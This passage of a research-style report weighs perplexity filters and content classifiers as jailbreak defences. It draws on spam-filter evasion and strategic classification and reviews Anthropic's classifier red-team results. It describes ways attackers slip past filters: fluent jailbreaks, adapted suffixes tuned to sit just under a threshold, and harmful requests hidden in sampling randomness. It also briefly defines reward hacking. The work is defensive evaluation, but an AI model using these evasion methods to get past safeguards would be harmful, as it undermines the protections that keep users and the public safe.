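*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which reward hacking occurs only if optimising for the proxy gives a worse true result than some baseline behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of correcting a flawed reward produces a reward that can't be hacked in this sense. For a perplexity filter, the natural baseline is the same service without one. Blocking inputs can't make more attacks succeed,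 but the filter could still make the service worse if its false alarms do more harm than the attacks it stops would have done.

### Spam filters and informed spammers

Spam filters are a closer precedent for input filters than reward models are, because both kinds of filter have to sort texts whose writers want to get past them. Nobody outside the company training a reward model is trying to manipulate its scores during training.

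In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested a common type of spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter weighed the evidence from each word separately and added it up. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could make up to 20 small changes to each message, and built a second filter that accounted for the changes such a spammer would find worthwhile.

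| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, ordinary spam | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, informed spammer | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, informed spammer | 93 | 0 |

The informed spammer reduced the standard filter's recall from 80% to zero. When each change had to keep roughly the same meaning, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164, so this requirement limited the spammer.

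The second filter's success depended on the generous assumptions that its designers knew the spammer's costs and aims and that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides continue adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers stopped using a kind of change, the filter no longer treated it as suspicious, so they could use it again.

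Lowd and Meek criticised these assumptions as unrealistic in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) and ran a larger test. They trained two types of filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either type, and one who could send test messages needed far fewer changes. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, also drops the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.

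Of the two spam filters, the one that was more accurate on ordinary spam was also more vulnerable to attack. With both set to a 10% false positive rate, it missed 31% less ordinary spam than the other. But the most effective attack reduced the amount of spam it blocked by 99.9%, compared with 87% for the other filter. Anyone expecting attacks would have chosen the wrong filter if they had tested only on ordinary spam.

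Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. After they added altered messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and it assumes that the defender can retrain faster than spammers adapt.

Retraining is much less useful for a filter based on perplexity alone. Lowd and Meek's spam filters had nearly 290,000 features, so if spammers made one feature misleading, retraining could reduce its weight and increase the weights of others. A perplexity filter compares one number with a threshold, so retraining can only move the threshold, which doesn't help against fluent jailbreaks.

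### Unread books and the price of changing

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies how people respond to a published rule. It opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents could fill an attic with unread ones, and the number would no longer be a good predictor of how well a child does.

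They model this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and can change an input at some cost. Contestant's payoff is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury's score depends on how often the classifier gives the correct label for the *original* input.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 units. A family will then buy at most 49 books, because 50 would cost 2 units. If the school sets its threshold at 150, a family with 101 books will buy 49 more, but a family with 100 will not buy 50. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but some of their families had to buy books just to reach the threshold.

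The same adjustment would make a perplexity filter unusable if attackers can easily change their inputs. Suppose that their inputs start with perplexities above 1,000, or 6.9 nats per token, and that they can lower this by up to 4 nats. To catch all of them, the developer would have to set the threshold at 2.9 nats, a perplexity of about 18, which would flag a normal English request with a perplexity of 20. Jailbreaks copied from a forum are an even bigger problem, since many have ordinary perplexity without any changes.

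Jury's best choice can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like those in the book example, where the cost of a change depends only on how valuable the starting and final inputs are. For general costs, they show that finding even an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier.

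Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret isn't reliable, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. A better option is to use features that are expensive to change. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by altering each feature. For example, a spammer who wants people to visit a malicious web address can't remove it without defeating the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were partly wrong.

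The harmful request in a jailbreak is like the web address, because the attacker gets nothing without it. Unreadable text is more like the books in the attic. It happened to accompany some attacks, but attackers can drop it without loss if they have another way to make the model comply.

### When the mix of attacks changes

A filter's recall can fall sharply when attackers switch to a different kind of attack, even if nobody finds a way to disguise an input. Suppose a filter catches 96% of gibberish attacks and no fluent ones. If 60 of every 100 attacks are gibberish, its recall, the share of all attacks it catches, is 57.6%. If attackers move to fluent jailbreaks until only 10 in 100 attacks are gibberish, the same filter's recall falls to 9.6%.

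Attackers don't need to understand the filter for this to happen. Suppose that after each round, half of the attackers whose gibberish was blocked switch to a fluent jailbreak and the rest keep using gibberish. Over three rounds, the number of gibberish attacks falls from 60 to 31, then 16, then 8, and the filter's recall falls from 57.6% to 8.1%. By blocking gibberish, the filter shifts attacks toward the kind it can't detect. False alarms continue at the same rate, so they make up a growing share of its flags.

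The filter can still be useful despite its lower recall, because the attackers may have switched to a method that succeeds less often. Suppose that gibberish succeeds in 80% of attempts that reach the model and fluent jailbreaks in 20%. Without a filter, if 60 of every 100 attacks are gibberish and the rest are fluent, 56 succeed. With the filter, if only 10 are gibberish, about 18 succeed. The filter now catches fewer than one attack in ten, but it has prevented most of the successful attacks by leading attackers to abandon the more effective method. If fluent jailbreaks also succeeded 80% of the time, successes would fall only from 80 to 72.

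A developer therefore can't tell from recall alone how much a filter helps after attackers have responded to it. The developer would also need to know what attackers do instead and how often it works. The assumed starting mix may be too favourable to the filter, since Creo and colleagues' data suggest that gibberish was already rare in the jailbreak attempts they studied.

### Where the comparison breaks down

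Optimisation against a reward model has no natural end, since a higher proxy score always counts as an improvement. An attacker facing a filter only has to score below the threshold and gains nothing by going lower. The adapted suffixes in the n-gram tests, for example, scored just below the limit. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore has no direct counterpart in a filter, and we should not expect their formulas to describe one. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model fits better because it uses a threshold.

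A developer who trains against a reward model can also decide when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, a penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The developer of a filter can't decide when the search for weaknesses stops, because outsiders are doing the searching. Spreading training over several rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh human feedback, should also reduce overoptimisation, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. The equivalent for a filter is retraining, but a single threshold leaves very little to retrain.

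Attackers can't change their inputs freely, because changes take effort and the inputs still have to serve their purpose. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. A jailbreak likewise has to keep working after the attacker has made it more predictable, and some attackers will give up if that takes too much effort. Goodhart's law alone therefore can't show that a perplexity filter is worthless. Whether the filter protects a model depends on how hard it is for attackers to find a predictable input that works, and adaptive tests have found that this takes little effort.

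## What is a surface filter still good for?

A perplexity filter can't be a chatbot's main protection, because fluent jailbreaks pass it and attackers who know about it can find other strings that pass. A developer might still use one alongside a content classifier, though how much it adds depends on what the classifier misses.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published detailed results for its content classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how they are trained. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separates forbidden topics from permitted ones. The version for chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals but allows explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category.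 The researchers then translate these texts, reword them and apply known jailbreak techniques. They add ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms, then train Claude models on the whole collection.

One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it and can stop it partway. The second doesn't depend on how odd the input looks. If an optimised suffix makes the chatbot write forbidden instructions, the instructions are usually still readable.

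Anthropic tested two versions with very different drawbacks. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

The later version, which covers chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from its training, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to only about 19 extra refusals. It was larger for chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise recall on their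 jailbreak data, within limits on false alarms, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which needs much less computation. It uses *activations*, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

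The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got answers to more than five target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
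|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the first classifier system, not to the chatbot. The reduction in compute is convincing, but the evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the main programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

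One of the main arguments for perplexity used to be that it takes little compute. But a developer who runs the chatbot can now use a probe to get a score based on meaning with almost no extra compute. Perplexity still has the advantage of needing no labelled examples of harm and no access to the chatbot's internals.

### Content classifiers use surface cues too

A classifier trained to recognise harm can learn to recognise words that often accompany it. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested this with 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in prompt injection. In one, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Four open-source detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. The rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, because Li and Liu picked words that are much more common in attacks than in normal text. *CAPTURE*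 (2025) also attributes false alarms in such detectors to their reliance on keywords.

Li and Liu exposed the problem by giving their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags reveals a bias. They then had a language model write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and added those sentences to the training data. The retrained detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across harmless inputs, attacks and sentences with trigger words.

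Newer classifiers seem to make this mistake less often. When Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Safety Reconstructed*, the false positive rate of IBM's Granite Guardian rose from 1.77% to 10.62% as the number of trigger words increased, while the other classifiers' rates stayed low. Classifiers that check answers can make the opposite mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that many of them treat refusal-like wording as a sign that an answer is safe, and that smaller models are generally more susceptible.

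Classifiers can also learn to recognise where a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 99.6 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 91.2 when Fomin left each dataset out of training before testing on it. On harmless Enron emails, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't.

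Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising the dataset was often enough to give the right label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells AI security products, but the datasets are public and the code is available.

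Even so, the probe flagged many inputs that perplexity can't catch. When trained without AdvBench, it still flagged 90.8% of AdvBench's plain harmful requests, all of which pass the perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested. On HarmBench, it flagged only 42.8%.

Lek and colleagues suspect that shortcuts arise because most classifiers learn to predict only a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of a prompt's tokens and estimates how well a language model can restore them, once with the prompt labelled safe and once with it labelled unsafe. The difference between the two log probabilities estimates the log likelihood ratio, which perplexity alone can't provide. LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank among the classifiers compared on seven benchmarks held out from its training. However, a model with 8 billion parameters has to process each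 prompt at least twice, so LLaDA-Guard needs far more compute than a probe.

### Why no cheap filter can come with a guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Their maker can create them quickly, but anyone else needs a long time to solve them, even with many computers working in parallel.

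The puzzle in the proof asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known general method is to start with r and square it t times, each time keeping the remainder. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Suppose that n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver has to do ten squarings. The maker can first reduce the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then calculate 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a large t, the difference can be enormous.

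The rest of the proof relies on the random numbers a language model uses to pick each token. Ball and colleagues design a sampling method that lets a program recover those numbers from the finished text and the model that produced it. They then replace the random numbers with an encrypted harmful request, whose key is the solution to a puzzle. Anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle can't distinguish the encrypted request from random numbers, so the text looks like innocent text from the same source. A fast filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, but the target model does, and it can then recover the request and follow it.

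Perplexity can't help here, because these prompts have practically the same distribution of perplexity as harmless ones. The same is true of any other statistic a fast filter could compute, including a content classifier's score.

The theorem doesn't show that any existing chatbot behaves like this. Ball and colleagues built the target model to decode hidden messages. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have led to real losses in cryptography, such as a 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars through Ethereum smart contracts. That is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it doesn't help estimate how many real attacks a filter would miss. A filter could catch 99% of the attacks on a particular service without contradicting the theorem.

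The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that run as long as the model. Ball and colleagues prove related results for slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key. The theorem doesn't directly cover probes either, because it concerns filters outside the model and a probe uses the model's own activations.

### Sending flagged inputs to a second check

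Jain and colleagues suggested passing flagged inputs to other defences instead of refusing them. On a service with 1,000,000 inputs a day, a filter that flags 6.3% of them would send about 63,000 to a second check. If the second check wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless inputs it receives, the service will wrongly refuse about 630 inputs a day instead of nearly 63,000.

Routing makes false alarms much less harmful, but it can't catch attacks that the filter lets through. In the earlier example, the filter flags only 48 of 1,000 harmful inputs because nearly all the rest are ordinary prose. If the second check catches 90% of harmful inputs, the two together stop about 43. Running the second check on every input would stop about 900, but it would require roughly 16 times as many checks and cause about 10,000 wrongful refusals.

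If inputs get only one check of their meaning, a perplexity filter should therefore not decide which ones get it. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, nearly the same share as in this example, but it selects exchanges based on signs of harm. In the earlier version with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. A perplexity threshold that flagged as large a share of fluent jailbreaks would also flag most ordinary prose.

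It makes more sense to run a content classifier on every input and give highly unusual ones an additional check. That check has to work well on the inputs that perplexity tends to flag, such as code, account numbers and Finnish, so the 1% error rate in the example may be optimistic. The check could be a language model asked to judge the input, but the result depends heavily on how the developer words the question. Fomin tried four wordings with the same model and found that it caught between 11% and 93% of planted instructions, with false positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%.

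### When a second layer helps

Adding a filter raises recall only if it catches inputs that the existing checks miss. Suppose that a content classifier misses 10% of harmful inputs and a perplexity filter catches 5% of them, and that the service acts on a flag from either. The combined result depends on which 5% the perplexity filter catches:

| The perplexity filter catches | Harmful inputs that both miss |
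|---|---|
| Only inputs that the classifier also catches | 10% |
| Inputs unrelated to the classifier's mistakes | 9.5% |
| Only inputs that the classifier misses | 5% |

The perplexity filter adds its own false alarms in all three cases. The first case may roughly describe optimised suffixes, because a suffix normally follows a plain harmful request that a content classifier can recognise. But the suffix might also confuse the classifier, so a developer has to test the combination.

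Fomin's results include two filters with very different strengths, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard. Fomin doesn't report how they would do together, but the separate rates set limits on it. The combination must catch at least as much as the better filter and at most the sum of the two:

| Inputs | Prompt Guard 2 flags | Llama Guard flags | At least one flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% to 100% |
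| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% to 77.4% |
| Planted instructions | 37.3% | 27.4% | 37.3% to 64.7% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Harmless inputs | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% to 3.4% |

Each filter has a serious gap that the other fills, and their combined false positive rate is at most 3.4%. But for jailbreaks and planted instructions, adding the second filter could raise the detection rate by anywhere from zero to nearly 30 percentage points, depending on how much the two filters' detections overlap.

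Anthropic's tests show a similar effect. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a small external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights using the test data, which makes every combination look better, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

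### Jobs that suit a surface statistic

Surface statistics work better for detecting properties of a text's form. For example, a low number of characters per token is good evidence that English text has been encoded. A service can then try to decode the text and pass the result to a content classifier, without treating the encoding itself as a sign of harm. The classifier would block an encoded request for a weapon but allow an encoded question about a video game.

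Perplexity filtering can also increase the computation an attack requires, but the largest measured increase was only about sevenfold. It may be more useful for finding accounts used to search for jailbreaks, since a search can take thousands of queries. An account with 1,000 flags in 2,000 inputs stands out even if each flag is weak evidence. A Finnish speaker's account might stand out too, so the pattern should lead to a review, not an automatic ban. Monitoring accounts would not detect searches that attackers run on their own copies of open models.

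Surface filters are better suited to cleaning training data than to screening user inputs, because most people who publish web pages aren't trying to get past a filter, and wrongly discarding a page does less damage than wrongly refusing a user. Systematic errors still matter, though. A filter based on English text could remove most pages in another language and leave the finished model worse at that language. And someone who plants pages to influence a model may adapt them to get past the filter.

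### Testing a filter before relying on it

Pratap and colleagues end their audit with four steps for anyone about to deploy a defence. The first is to write down the assumption the defence relies on. For windowed perplexity, the assumption could be that harmful inputs contain a run of ten tokens that ordinary inputs almost never contain. Before writing the filter's code, a developer can check this against harmful inputs the service has already received.

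The second step is to estimate how many false alarms a perplexity filter will raise for each harmful input it catches. Pratap and colleagues do an equivalent calculation for defences that take a vote among several altered copies of a prompt. With fewer than six copies, even a unanimous vote can't provide the statistical guarantee at the usual 95% confidence level.

The next step is to measure both how much a defence helps and how much it harms. In 11 of the audit's 30 combinations of model and defence, single-message attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The largest rise, from 24% to 38%, occurred on Phi-4 with a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt. With 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result that strong, so this rise needs a repeat test. A perplexity filter does harm by blocking harmless users, so tests should measure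 how often that happens.

The fourth step is to include at least one kind of multi-turn attack, because results on single messages did not predict how the models did in conversations.

The checklist and the audit both omit two tests that are very important for perplexity. One is to measure false positives on the service's own traffic, separately for each language and type of text. Each group needs a large sample. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless Finnish messages, its false positive rate could still be about 1%. About 3,000 harmless messages without a flag would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

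The other is an adaptive test. Anthropic's first programme is a useful model because Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a jailbreak. The programme also exposed a programming error that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The error let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer, and one reported jailbreak seemed to succeed only because of it.

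An evaluation should report recall separately for each kind of attack, with and without adaptation to the filter. If the filter has a trained component, the evaluation should also include datasets not used in training. All recall figures should use the same threshold as the false positive rate.
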